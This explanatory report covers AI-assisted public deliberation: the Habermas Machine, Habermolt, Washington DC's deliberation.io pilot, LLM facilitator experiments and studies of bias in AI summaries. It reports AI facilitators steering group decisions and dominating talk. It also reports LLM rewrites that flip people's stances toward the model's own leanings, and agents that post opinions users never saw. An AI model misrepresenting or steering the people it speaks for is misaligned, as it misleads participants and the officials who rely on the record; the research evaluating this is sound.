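The study tested no group larger than five people, although the developers present scale as one of the system's main advantages. An LLM can read a thousand opinions at once, but Tessler and colleagues concede that the resulting statement might be short and bland, and that people would struggle to check it for invented opinions.

The proposed solution is to work in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten, and the system would write a statement for each table. It would then write one for each cluster of ten tables, and a final one for all ten clusters. Of these 111 statements, residents could inspect the three that cover their own table to see where a point had disappeared.

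Staging could let a minority determine the final text. If a majority decided the outcome at every stage, six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters would be enough, or 216 people out of 1,000. Random seating would make this very unlikely, but a minority spread evenly across the tables could still lose at every one of them and have no influence at the next stage.

The system relies on people stating their opinions honestly. Participants in the experiments had little reason not to, but in a consultation with real stakes, a campaign group that learned how the software responds to critiques could coordinate what its members wrote. The developers call for more research on this.

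They also stress that the statements are proposals, which people can amend or reject, and that the system isn't meant to make binding policy. This answers the objection that approving a text is different from making a decision, but it leaves the decision to someone else. A council that received a popular statement about road users would still have to choose a scheme, fund it and explain its choice to the people who lost out.

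### Habermolt: AI agents that deliberate for people

The Habermas Machine still takes each person about 15 minutes per question. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that removes most of that effort. An AI agent interviews its user and stores what it learns in a text file. It then checks for new discussions at intervals the user sets, joins those it judges it has enough information about, and writes an opinion on the user's behalf.

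The agents can also propose group statements, and they rank all the candidates. The Schulze method picks the winner, which can change whenever an agent joins or a user edits something. Users can correct any opinion, and a weekly email shows them the action most likely to have misrepresented them.

By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues measured the similarity of opinions within each discussion, where 1 means practically identical. Average similarity was 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote unprompted and 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 unprompted opinions began with the same phrase. The agents seem to have used the LLM's default views when they lacked information about their users, although only 33 opinions in the comparison came from topic interviews.

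Of the 91 people whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied with the opinions their agents submitted, or may never have looked at them.

An action can count as participation even if it takes little effort. A vote on Polis takes seconds, but the voter has read the statement and chosen an answer. A Habermolt user who completes an interview about the topic has also taken part. Someone whose agent joins a discussion without their knowledge has not taken part, even if the agent guesses their opinion accurately, and they haven't deliberated either, since they heard no other views. Counting the 2,404 opinions as contributions from the public would hide the difference between these users. Low and colleagues acknowledge that the platform can't yet show whether it changes anyone's mind.

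The researchers also ran a small test of the vagueness problem, using data from ten Habermolt discussions to compare ten ways of producing a group statement. Two LLMs judged how well each statement represented the agents' views and how easily a policymaker could act on it. Habermolt's own method was rated the most representative, but the two judges gave it only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easy it was to act on. They gave 3.9 and 2.9 to a single LLM told to "be specific".

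Low and colleagues conclude that designers have to trade specificity against representativeness. The size of the trade-off depends heavily on which AI model judges the statements. OpenAI's model judged the specific statement more representative than a standard summary in only 26% of comparisons, against 62% for the site's method. With Anthropic's model, the figures were 87% and 93%, which would mean that specific wording loses almost no representativeness. People's own ratings would be better evidence than either model's judgments.

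### Use by public bodies

No public body is known to have used the Habermas Machine in a consultation since 2024, so the evidence for it still comes from experiments. The government of Washington, DC, has piloted a different platform, deliberation.io, according to The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC*.

The shortage of real cases may be due more to institutions than to the software. Weinberg (2026) argues that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI. In DeepMind's experiments, an LLM generated questions from 175 examples, and the researchers removed unsuitable questions. A public body would have to choose the question itself, recruit people affected by the answer and say in advance what it would do with the statement they endorsed.

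## Washington, DC, and recent experiments: language models as live facilitators

In 2025 the government of Washington, DC, began asking people about AI policy on deliberation.io, a website from researchers at Stanford University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The Habermas Machine drafts statements for a group to rank, whereas deliberation.io can also question people individually while they are still forming their views.

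Earlier tools gave the model a less direct role. In a 2023 experiment, an LLM suggested more respectful wordings for messages that people were about to send in a political argument. Newer facilitation agents write their own messages to participants, and can raise a point that nobody has mentioned or choose the next question.

### What Washington asked and heard

The Stanford Daily reports that the developers started in March 2025 with online and in-person discussions about AI in education. The city then built a pilot around a public meeting on the evening of 15 July. A press release from the city's Office of the Chief Technology Officer (OCTO), *Bowser Administration Announces First-of-Its-Kind AI Pilot Program* (2025), invited residents to register and promised a report after the pilot.

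Participants were therefore self-selected. More than 100 residents took part, according to OCTO's *AI Public Listening Session* (2025), a set of slides for a follow-up meeting in November. That is about one in 7,000 of the city's roughly 700,000 residents. The figure covers both the website and the breakout groups that people facilitated, so it doesn't show how many used the software. The slides describe participants as homeowners, renters, caregivers or parents, and students or working professionals. These groups overlap and are hard to compare with census figures on age or income.

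The website stayed open after the meeting. Four months after the launch, StateScoop's *Washington, D.C.’s civic engagement platform is bringing residents into AI policymaking* reported that the whole consultation was about one question, "How much should DC Government be involved in supporting AI innovation?" But OCTO's November agenda lists almost the same question as new, and the July answers it records are about a different subject, how the city should use AI in its own services.

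The city doesn't check whether participants live there. Stephen Miller, its chief technology officer, told StateScoop that this suits the city because it also wants to hear from commuters. Lula Chen, research director of the MIT Governance Lab, wrote that most users were residents and employees spread across all eight wards. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) lists identity verification as one of deliberation.io's safeguards, but confirming that someone is a real person doesn't show where they live.

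Residents asked officials for a single way into city services that doesn't require knowing which agency does what (a "no wrong front door" in the slides). Homeowners wanted one online profile covering their taxes and permits, and renters wanted a chatbot for rights, benefits and service requests. Residents also asked for plain language and protection for their data.

The slides contain no vote counts and no opposing views. They present the request as a unified message from every group, although one of the website's main features shows how opinions differ. OCTO writes that the feedback "validates" a $4.5 million investment in the city's web portals for the 2026 financial year. If the city had already planned this spending, residents supported the decision but didn't cause it.

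OCTO promised to publish a summary report, share it with the city's advisory group on AI values and use the findings to guide spending on AI and the portals. The public can check these commitments, but the report was due at the end of the pilot, and the city had set no end date when StateScoop asked. Miller's office was considering local budgets as a later topic, which would be a harder test because people would have to say what they would give up.

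The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also reports using the platform with partners in Ghana. Topics across the two countries have included AI, human rights and governance reforms.

### The four parts of deliberation.io

Pei, Enríquez and colleagues (2025) explain in *DELIBERATION.IO* that organisers assemble each discussion from modules such as rating scales, text boxes and background information. For example, a resident who thinks Washington should subsidise AI start-ups first works alone, choosing a point on a scale from opposition to support and writing down a reason. Participants can change their answers as they go.

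The second part is a chat that the developers call Socratic dialogue. The LLM asks questions that prompt people to examine their own views. For example, it might ask this resident what the subsidy should achieve. The third part, Face of the Crowd, is a chart of everyone's answers. Participants can also vote on one another's comments but, as on Polis, can't reply to them.

The fourth part, Dynamic Deliberation, works in rounds. An LLM reads the comments, drafts a statement of what the group seems to agree on, puts it to a vote and proposes a narrower question for the next round. For example, if most people accept subsidies for firms that hire locally, the model could draft a statement to that effect and then propose a question about how many of the jobs should go to residents.

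Washington may not have used this last part. Miller told StateScoop that participants answered follow-up questions "that we put together with the Deliberation.io team", which suggests that people wrote them. In December 2025, Pei and colleagues still listed "dynamic deliberations", which adapt the sequence of modules to participants' answers, as in beta testing.

### Testing the parts separately

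The chat has the most evidence behind it. *Beyond argumentation* reports two experiments on the platform, with 5,000 participants in total. Both were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their planned analysis before seeing the results. The first experiment compared the chat with reflective writing, an AI that helped people manage their emotions and an AI that corrected their grammar. People with extreme positions on gun restrictions related to mental health moderated their positions more after the chat than after the other three.

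The second experiment compared the chat against grammar correction, on the topics of abortion, handguns and voter identification. Participants with extreme views again moved towards the middle. They also gave more money across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. The effects were largest on abortion, and only some lasted a month.

Participants felt as much in control as those in the comparison groups. However, the change was concentrated among people who had little confidence in their initial view or who tended to follow cues from political elites. Some may have reconsidered their reasons, while others may have deferred to a chatbot that seemed to doubt them. An analysis of the conversations partly supports the first explanation, because people considered more alternative perspectives. However, the quality of their arguments didn't account for the change.

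The developers tested Face of the Crowd on whether the government should use the military against peaceful protesters. People who saw the chart agreed more across party lines that peaceful protest deserved protection, and were more willing to sign a petition or contact a representative. Showing the chart could help when people wrongly believe that their opponents hold extreme views. On an open website like Washington's, though, the chart shows only the views of people who chose to take part, and participants could easily mistake these for the views of the whole city.

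The controlled test of Dynamic Deliberation used the same subject. Participants rated their support for military force from 0 to 100, wrote a comment of up to 280 characters and voted on other people's comments. In the treatment groups, the LLM then proposed a consensus statement and a new question, while the control groups kept the original question. The researchers compared the variety of topics and words, the spread of votes, and whether participants preferred a standard petition or one the AI had written from the discussion.

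*Beyond Moderation* reports that AI facilitation led to more nuanced conversations and to outcomes that participants preferred, and that these effects were strongest among those whose initial views were most extreme. The published summary doesn't describe the sample or give the size of the effects, so it's hard to know how much they would matter in a consultation.

The comparison also doesn't show how much the AI contributed, because a group that gets a new question will probably use new words and raise new topics, whoever wrote the question. A third set of groups, with follow-up questions from a person or a list prepared in advance, would show whether the LLM's questions were better.

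### Dividing $7,200 among charities

A Google DeepMind study included groups without a facilitator and measured the result separately from participants' opinions of the process. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people, in groups of three, to help divide $7,200 among nine charities. In each of three rounds, each participant privately split a budget among three charities, discussed it with the group by text for five minutes, then privately split it again.

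The first experiment, with 68 groups, compared three LLMs given the same simple instructions. The second, with 225 groups, compared two kinds of facilitator with no facilitator. One kind mainly summarised the conversation, while the other looked for problems in it, such as agreement without reasons, and responded with questions or prompts.

The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha, which they converted to a scale from 0 to 100:

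**alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)**

**consensus score = 25 + 75 × alpha**

A group of three scores 100 if all its members choose the same split, and 25 if they agree no more than chance would predict. Facilitation did not raise this score by a statistically significant amount, but the median after discussion was already 100, which left little room for improvement. The researchers had also told participants that groups in closer agreement would have more influence over the donations. People in a real dispute over a city budget would have stronger reasons to hold out.

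Participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator. Many praised it for including everyone, but turns were shared no more equally than in groups without one. The table gives averages for a five-minute discussion. Unevenness is the variance in the number of turns among the three participants, so a lower figure means turns were shared more equally.

| Facilitator | Words from the three participants together | Words from the facilitator | Unevenness |
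|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | |
| GPT-5 mini | 100 | 579 | 2.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 116 | 539 | 1.75 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 122 | 226 | 2.51 |
| **Second experiment** | | | |
| None | 134 | 0 | 2.22 |
| Summarising | 128 | 186 | 2.39 |
| Looking for problems | 132 | 120 | 2.14 |

GPT-5 mini wrote almost six times as much as the three people combined. Participants still preferred it and Gemini to Claude, which wrote the least. An organiser who chose a facilitator based on these ratings could end up with one that takes over the conversation. All three models were small, fast ones from 2025, and newer models may be better at staying quiet when they should.

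The facilitators also changed how groups divided the money. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less in groups with the problem-seeking facilitator than in groups without a facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summariser. With three charities, the average share is about 33%, so 5.5 points is about a sixth of it. Nobody had instructed the software to disfavour this charity, but Parisi and colleagues found that facilitators often repeated and formalised participants' unusual proposals, which may have made those proposals seem more legitimate.

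This part of the analysis was exploratory. It compared two facilitators across nine charities, which makes 18 comparisons, any of which could look significant by chance. Both results would remain significant after a strict correction for this. But members of a group usually ended up with the same split, so if the statistical test treated them as independent, it overstated the certainty. A repeat of the experiment that named the charity in advance would show whether the results hold.

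### Recommended comments and missing arguments

A field experiment in Germany shows why it helps to compare an AI feature with a non-AI version. In *Supporting Online Discussions*, Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues (2025) added two modules to adhocracy+, an open-source participation platform. One module shows each participant a comment from the opposing side and invites a reply. The other scores comments for qualities such as justification and respect, then highlights the three highest-scoring at the top of the page.

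In July 2024, 1,356 people recruited through a survey company spent ten days discussing euthanasia or alcohol sales in a simulated citizens' assembly. Some groups had one of the AI modules, others had a module that looked the same but picked comments at random, and a control group had neither.

People who received AI-selected comments wrote an average of 12.7 comments each, compared with 13.0 for those who received random comments and 9.2 for the control group. Both groups that received comments were also more likely than the control group to feel that participants responded to one another. Inviting people to reply therefore seems to have worked, but using AI to select the comments added little. Highlighting top comments had no significant effect on activity or satisfaction, whether they were picked by AI or at random.

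The AI may have been too inaccurate to test the idea fairly. It correctly identified which side a comment was on 74% of the time on its test data, but if opinion in a group were evenly split, a random comment would come from the opposing side about half the time. Behrendt and colleagues also note that a less strict statistical method finds some advantages for the AI versions. For now, a council with a small budget could get most of the benefit from a pop-up that shows a random comment.

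In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) tested a bot developed in Zurich that adds arguments a group hasn't raised. They ran two preregistered experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people, in which groups of four or five discussed AI in healthcare by text for ten minutes. After two, five and eight minutes, an LLM compared the conversation with a list of arguments that the researchers had compiled from the answers of 66 experts. The bot then posted one of the missing arguments in the form "Have you considered...?"

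The second experiment varied how the bot appeared to participants. The table shows the average number of distinct arguments per group. It also shows how representative people found the discussion compared with groups that had no bot, as a difference in standard deviations.

| Bot's name in the chat | Distinct arguments | Felt representativeness |
|---|---|---|
| No bot | 15.4 | (baseline) |
| Alex | 16.2 | −0.07 (not significant) |
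| Alex (AI Participant) | 16.4 | −0.15 |
| Alex (Moderator) | 17.4 | −0.19 |
| Alex (AI Moderator) | 16.6 | −0.19 |

Participants raised significantly more arguments when the bot was a moderator, whether or not it was labelled as AI. With the label, they raised 1.2 more arguments per group, and the bot had supplied three. Some of the increase may just be people answering the bot, since the count includes arguments they mention in response to it, but a group still learns something by discussing an argument it would otherwise have missed.

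Vuk and colleagues found no improvement in how evenly people took part. In the second experiment, participants with a bot also felt they had less opportunity to contribute. In the charity study, by contrast, people felt more included, although the balance of turns hadn't changed. Anyone relying only on feedback forms would have thought the charity facilitator fairer than it was and missed the main benefit of the Zurich bot.

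### The AI penalty

All these results come from people who had already agreed to take part. A separate survey experiment measured people's willingness to join. The researchers described a public discussion and randomly varied whether AI or people would facilitate and moderate it. Respondents were significantly less willing to join the AI version and expected its discussion to be of lower quality. The researchers call this the AI penalty.

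People who thought AI benefited society were less put off, as were those who tended to attribute human qualities to it. Political interest and enjoyment of mental effort also affected willingness to take part. An AI-run consultation could therefore miss AI sceptics as well as the people who rarely join any consultation.

Washington used an AI platform to ask how far the government should support AI, so people who distrust the technology may have stayed away. If they did, the results would make the public look more favourable to AI than it is. Their absence might hardly matter on a question about bus routes. The city could reduce the risk by also asking the question on paper or at ordinary meetings and comparing the answers.

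This reluctance also affects how people judge a facilitator's messages. *AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation* describes an experiment in which participants read a heated conversation followed by a facilitator's message, which was identical for everyone but labelled as AI for some and human for others. Those who saw the AI label rated the facilitator as less warm and less competent. Participants who had been exposed to the AI facilitator were considerably less averse to it, though they had only read its messages. A second study, in which people talk to an AI facilitator live, was still in progress.

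People who have used an AI facilitator tend to be more positive, but they are often comparing it with a different alternative. Participants in the charity study compared it with having no facilitator, while the survey respondents compared it with a human one. Someone could reasonably prefer AI to no facilitator and still prefer a human. The Finnish trial of Stanford's platform, which compared automated and human moderation, found lower satisfaction with the software.

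The results also depend on who took part and who finished. Participants in the charity study earned $15 an hour and came from an online research panel, so they were probably more comfortable with unfamiliar software than the average resident. The study excluded any group that lost a member during a round, which left 675 of the 796 people recruited for the second experiment. Some dropouts may have disliked the facilitator, and their opinions aren't in the results.

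A city could measure the penalty by inviting a random sample of residents and telling half that AI would facilitate and half that a person would. Comparing who turned up from each half would show how people behave when attending means giving up an evening, which a survey can't. If far fewer people came after the AI invitation, the city could let residents choose their facilitator, much as Greater Cambridge lets people opt out of AI summaries.

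### How a facilitator can steer a discussion

A facilitator that chooses the next question can influence the outcome, even if it never expresses an opinion. Suppose 60 residents discuss AI in city services. Nearly all want AI to translate official letters, but they are split over letting it rank applications for public housing. A facilitator that asks which languages to start with will probably get a popular statement about translation. The record could then omit the disagreement over housing, which is the part officials most need to hear about.

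Dynamic Deliberation's design exposes it to this risk. According to *Beyond Moderation*, its questions are meant to refine and extend "areas of emerging consensus". This is sensible when a group needs a joint proposal, but it's a poor way to find out what divides a city. Participants can vote on the consensus statement, and the design also provides for a vote on the next question. But in the controlled test, they couldn't reject the AI's question, and the discussion stopped after two rounds.

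A small Dutch experiment suggests that seeking consensus can also reinforce a group's starting position. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues had 16 master's students discuss two climate policies in groups of four. One facilitator summarised and looked for common ground. The other introduced a point of view missing from the discussion, based on a national survey of more than 12,000 people. More participants moved further in their group's initial direction with the consensus-seeking facilitator. With only eight discussions, the experiment does little more than justify a larger trial.

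In a pilot study by the deliberation.io team, some participants first saw comments close to their own view and then increasingly different ones, while others saw comments in a random order. The first group felt better represented and found the process more legitimate. An organiser could use this ordering to ease people into a difficult disagreement, or to make a weak consultation feel fairer.

Human facilitators also steer discussions, and participants may not notice. But the different habits and blind spots of 50 human facilitators may partly cancel out. If 50 rooms use the same model with the same instructions, a small bias could push them all in the same direction. A list of vetted arguments, like the Zurich bot's, makes such a bias easier to find because outsiders can read every argument the bot might raise and count how often it picks each side.

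### Logs, disclosure and human control

The systems differ in what they record, what they tell participants and who can intervene.

| System | Records | What participants know | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| deliberation.io in Washington | Stores answers, votes and chat histories | The city announced it as an AI tool | Staff can pause a discussion; participants can change answers |
| Charity study | Transcripts and both sets of allocations | They saw names such as "Facilitator 1", but not its strategy | Researchers set the instructions; participants made the final allocations |
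| adhocracy+ modules | Stores the predicted side or quality score of each comment | They couldn't tell AI selection from random selection | Participants choose whether to reply |
| Zurich bot | Messages and the arguments they contain | Only some groups saw an AI label | Researchers wrote the list of arguments and the explanations |

Public bodies have little reason to hide the software once a discussion has started. In the Zurich experiment, the AI label made no statistically significant difference to the number of arguments people raised. The test may have missed a modest effect, but being honest with participants would justify a modest loss. The AI penalty arises earlier, when people decide whether to take part. A city that concealed the AI to raise turnout would risk losing people's trust when they found out.

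Washington's records are detailed, but outsiders can't easily use them. Miller said the public could scrutinise the data, but also that only the city's team and the university researchers had access to it. Publishing raw chat histories would endanger people's privacy, since they may reveal their health or immigration status while explaining an opinion. The city could release vote totals and comments with personal details removed, as Bowling Green did with its statements.

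The platform's code is public, but organisers can change the chat instructions, so the code alone doesn't show what the AI asked residents. According to Pei and colleagues, the software stores each discussion's modules and their order in a configuration that organisers can share. Washington could publish that configuration and the chat instructions. If it later uses Dynamic Deliberation, it could also publish every question the AI proposed, including those that staff or participants rejected, so that residents could check what happened to the argument about housing.

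## DeliberationBank: whose opinions survive an AI summary

An argument can also disappear after a discussion ends, when an LLM summarizes what people wrote. Suppose a city asks 100 residents about closing a shopping street to cars. Seventy support the plan, 20 oppose it because shops need deliveries, and 10 want to keep the disabled parking spaces outside the pharmacy. The LLM writes, "Most residents support the closure, but some have concerns about access." This is accurate, but a councillor who reads it won't find out about the parking spaces, which the city could probably keep.

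Some loss is unavoidable because a summary has limited space. If a 200-word summary gave each view space in proportion to its support, a view that 2% of people hold would get four words. An organiser who wants rare views to appear has to give them more than a proportional share of the space, and should tell readers so.

### Four kinds of error

| Error | Example from the street consultation |
|---|---|
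| False claim | "Residents asked for a tram line", although nobody mentioned one |
| Omission | The summary covers deliveries but not the parking spaces |
| Wrong proportions | "Residents are evenly split", although 70 out of 100 support the plan |
| Slanted wording | "A few people grumbled about parking", although they wrote that they couldn't reach the pharmacy without it |

False claims are the easiest errors to catch in a summary, because a reviewer can look for a comment that supports each sentence. Jigsaw checked Sensemaker's summaries for false claims. To catch an omission, a reviewer has to know what the comments said. Merging two objections under a vague name, such as "concerns about access", also omits what each one said, even though the summary appears to cover both.

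A summary can overrepresent a small group as well as a large one. Under one version of the grading instructions in *WARP* (2026), a study of AI answers about community opinion, a summary counts as misleading if it gives equal weight to a 10% minority and a 70% majority. In a news example from *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), the source material was evenly divided between left, centre and right, but 56% of the AI summary reflected the right and 11% the left.

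*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that when LLMs rewrote people's texts, they sometimes turned support into opposition or the reverse. These reversals disproportionately favored the side the model already leaned toward.

### How DeliberationBank works

In October 2025, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* introduced DeliberationBank, a collection of opinions and ratings for testing AI summaries. The researchers wrote ten questions on subjects such as tariffs, refugees, tipping and internet influencers. Half asked people to take a side and half were open-ended. For each question, 300 Americans wrote an opinion, for a total of 3,000.

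Five LLMs then wrote 750 summaries from samples of these opinions. The researchers recruited 4,500 more people, six for each summary. Each person wrote their own opinion on the question, then read the summary and rated it from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

- **Representativeness:** how far it reflected their own perspective.
- **Informativeness:** how much useful information it provided.
- **Neutrality:** whether it was balanced and unbiased.
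- **Policy approval:** whether they would accept policymakers using it to make decisions.

The raters also compared each summary with another summary of opinions on the same question. They hadn't written any of the opinions that the LLMs summarised, so a rater with a rare view could give a summary a low rating for representativeness simply because nobody in the sample shared that view.

The researchers used these ratings to train DeliberationJudge, a small language model that predicts how a person with a given opinion would rate a summary. This made a larger test affordable, in which 18 LLMs summarised between 10 and 300 opinions at a time and DeliberationJudge scored each summary against every opinion that went into it.

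### What the study found

The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and their scores were close together. GPT-5 Mini came first with an average of 0.622 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, came last with 0.550. These scores equal about 4.0 ("slightly good") and 3.4 on the original five-point scale. An organiser would gain little by switching from one leading model to another.

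Scores rose as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off. The researchers conclude that LLMs fail to use larger inputs. Another possible reason is that 100 opinions already contain most of the common views. A random sample of that size has an 87% chance of including at least one person from a group that makes up 2% of the population.

To study minority opinions, the researchers collected another 1,000 answers to each of two questions, one about tariffs and the other about how AI had changed people's lives. They asked people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and separately used software to pick out the answers whose meaning was most unusual. The table shows how much lower minority opinions, by each definition, scored for representativeness than the rest. One point on the five-point scale equals 0.125 on the scale from 0 to 1.

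| Minority | Question | Gap (0 to 1) | Gap in points out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who thought they differed from most | Tariffs | Up to 0.08 | Up to 0.64 |
| People who thought they differed from most | AI in your life | About 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Unusual answers | Tariffs | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Unusual answers | AI in your life | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Unusual answers | All ten questions | 0.036 | 0.29 |
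| Random selection, for comparison | All ten questions | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The gap appeared with every model in the ten-question test, so it's unlikely to be a quirk of one company's software. It was also fairly small on average. It was 34 times larger than the gap for randomly chosen opinions, a figure the study emphasises, but that second gap was so close to zero that almost any real difference would be many times larger.

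The two definitions picked out mostly different people. Those who felt they were in a minority often gave common answers, such as that they weren't sure what tariffs would do. One unusual answer came from a person who used AI to help brew kombucha. A fair summary of how AI has changed Americans' lives could leave that out, so good editing may explain part of this gap. Losing an unusual objection to a tariff is more serious, because the objection might be correct.

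The researchers asked the models for "an overall summary of the comments" and didn't ask them to protect minority views, so the results show what LLMs do by default. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) notes that having a model first work out how often each opinion occurs can improve its coverage of minority views, though less reliably in small models. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) recommends choosing a balanced subset of opinions before the LLM writes anything.

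### How far to trust the automated judge

The minority results depend on DeliberationJudge's scores, so its accuracy matters. On the ten questions it was trained on, its scores correlated with people's ratings at between 0.38 and 0.49, depending on the quality being rated (1 would be a perfect correlation and 0 no relationship). That is moderate, but the best general-purpose LLM averaged only about 0.20. On two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible work, DeliberationJudge's correlations fell to between 0.05 and 0.23. A council couldn't safely use it on a local planning question without collecting new ratings first.

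The study also reports that DeliberationJudge ranked models much as people did, with a correlation of 0.60 for representativeness. But this ranking covered only five models, and about one in six random orderings would match people's ranking at least as well.

DeliberationJudge may also score unusual opinions poorly because its training data included few of them. If it gives them low scores whatever the summary contains, some of the minority gap comes from the judge. The comparison with randomly chosen opinions wouldn't reveal this, because random opinions are mostly ordinary ones. Ratings from people who hold the unusual opinions would show whether the judge has this bias.

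A later paper, *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, cites the study as showing that summaries depend on the order of the input. The study's introduction mentions such a bias, but its own test, with two models and up to 1,000 comments at a time, found no consistent effect.

### Tests of newer models

*When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two older models on 1,260 public comments about an American rule on the foods that shops must stock if they accept SNAP, the federal food benefit. Each model labelled every comment as for or against the rule and named the comment's main argument.

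All four models were good at telling support from opposition, matching human labels 93% to 96% of the time on average. They differed widely in how they labelled the arguments. One model sorted the comments into an average of 137 themes and another into 237. All four agreed on the main theme of only 1.4% of comments, even after software had grouped labels with similar meanings. For example, a convenience-store worker wrote that having to display a set number of items would make fresh food spoil. GPT-5.4 labelled this as a burden on small stores, while Gemini labelled it as inventory waste. Both labels are reasonable, but a ministry might respond to the first with an exemption and to the second with a lower minimum.

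A fixed list of 17 categories raised full agreement to 30%. With that list, Gemini chose the same category as the human reader for 70% of comments, GPT-5.4 for 63%, and the weakest model for 41%. Newer models did better but still disagreed with the human reader on about a third of comments. Only one set of human labels was available, and another reader might have chosen differently.

In *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), LLMs wrote their own comments on proposed federal rules instead of summarising other people's. Only 18% to 30% of the AI feedback matched points that people had made. Most models agreed most with government commenters (up to 68% of their claims) and least with labour unions (as little as 26%). These results are a good reason not to ask an LLM what absent groups would have said, but they don't show that the same models would underrepresent unions when summarising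 comments the unions had sent.

Newer models therefore still have difficulty choosing themes. None of these 2026 studies repeats DeliberationBank's measurement of minority opinions, so the gap in current models could be smaller or larger. The levelling-off at 100 opinions may also have changed.

### Choosing real comments in proportion

An organiser can avoid some of these errors by publishing a few real comments instead of a rewritten summary, because software that only selects comments can't soften or invent them. The organiser still needs a rule for choosing which comments to publish, and the obvious rule can be unfair.

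Suppose 100 residents vote on comments about how to spend a grant, and the report has room for five comments. Sixty people approve all the comments about buses and nothing else. Another 20 approve only comments about playgrounds, and the last 20 approve only comments about libraries. If the report includes the five most approved comments, all five will be about buses, and 40 people will find nothing they support.

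Under a proportional rule, a group can claim a place if it is large enough and its members agree on something:

**people needed to claim a place = participants / places = 100 / 5 = 20**

Justified representation, a standard from the theory of committee elections, requires that no group of this size whose members all approve the same comment goes entirely unrepresented. One comment on each subject would satisfy it, and the other two could be about anything. A stricter version, balanced justified representation, assigns 20 people to each chosen comment. It doesn't allow 20 people who all approve the same comment to all be assigned to comments they don't approve. Two bus comments would cover only 40 of the 60 bus supporters, so the supporters are entitled to a third.

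| Rule | Buses | Playgrounds | Libraries | People who approve at least one chosen comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most approvals | 5 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Justified representation | At least 1 | At least 1 | At least 1 | 100 |
| Balanced justified representation | 3 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compared rules for selecting comments, using Americans' opinions about protest. On the divisive questions, choosing the most approved comments left at least as many people unrepresented as choosing at random. Proportional rules did better, particularly when only two or three comments could be selected. Favouring comments with support across political groups, as Polis can, usually did better than choosing the most approved comments but worse than proportional rules. When more comments could be selected, a rule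 that selected only for variety sometimes did best.

The participants had voted on only a few comments each, and software predicted the rest of their votes. Hafid and colleagues found the same pattern in a British dataset with complete votes, which makes the result more convincing. But they ran these comparisons on existing data, so the results don't show whether participants or officials would find the selections more useful.

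The guarantee also requires a minimum group size, which is twenty people when there are five places. Nineteen people who want a skate park can't claim a place, and an engineer who alone has noticed a safety problem could claim one only if there were as many places as participants. Doubling the places to ten would lower the minimum to ten people but make the report longer.

### Generative social choice

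Most written consultations have no votes, and the best wording for a group's view may not be in any one comment. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) extends proportional selection to statements that an LLM writes. The LLM predicts how well any given statement would express each participant's view, and it writes statements that suit a group as well as possible.

To produce five statements for 100 people, the software searches for a statement that a group of 20 would rate as highly as possible. It adds this statement to the list, sets aside the 20 people who would rate it highest, and repeats with the remaining 80. Fish and colleagues prove that the final list satisfies balanced justified representation. The proof covers every statement anyone could have written.

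However, it assumes that the LLM does both jobs perfectly. In tests with GPT-4o, predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) show in *Generative Social Choice* that the guarantee weakens gradually as errors grow. For example, if the LLM's statements attract only 80% of the support that the best possible ones would, a group needs 25 people instead of 20 to be sure of a place. An organiser can't calculate the real threshold without knowing how large the model's errors are.

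Boehmer and colleagues also limit the total length of the list. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, giving each opinion one sentence would wrongly make the split look even. Their version gives the larger group nine-tenths of the words.

Fish and colleagues tried the original method on abortion policy in August 2024. One hundred Americans wrote at length about their views, and GPT-4o produced five statements. Three were clearly pro-choice, one was clearly pro-life, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of hardship. Another 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Eighty-four of the 100 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

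A single ordinary request to GPT-4o for five statements did almost as well, with 78 out of 100. The difference is small for such an elaborate procedure. The guarantee is a stronger argument for the procedure, but the trial could test it only in part, because nobody can check a list against every possible statement. The largest group that would have preferred a statement from the other list had five people when the list came from the new method and nine when it came from the ordinary request. Both groups are well short of the 20 people needed to claim a place.

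The participants also spent about 26 minutes on the survey, far longer than most people would spend responding to a council. Boehmer and colleagues tested their version on shorter texts, including comments by 41 people in a Polis discussion about Bowling Green. Its statements scored better than those from an ordinary request, but GPT-4o both wrote the statements and estimated how much people would like them.

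### Checks an organiser can apply

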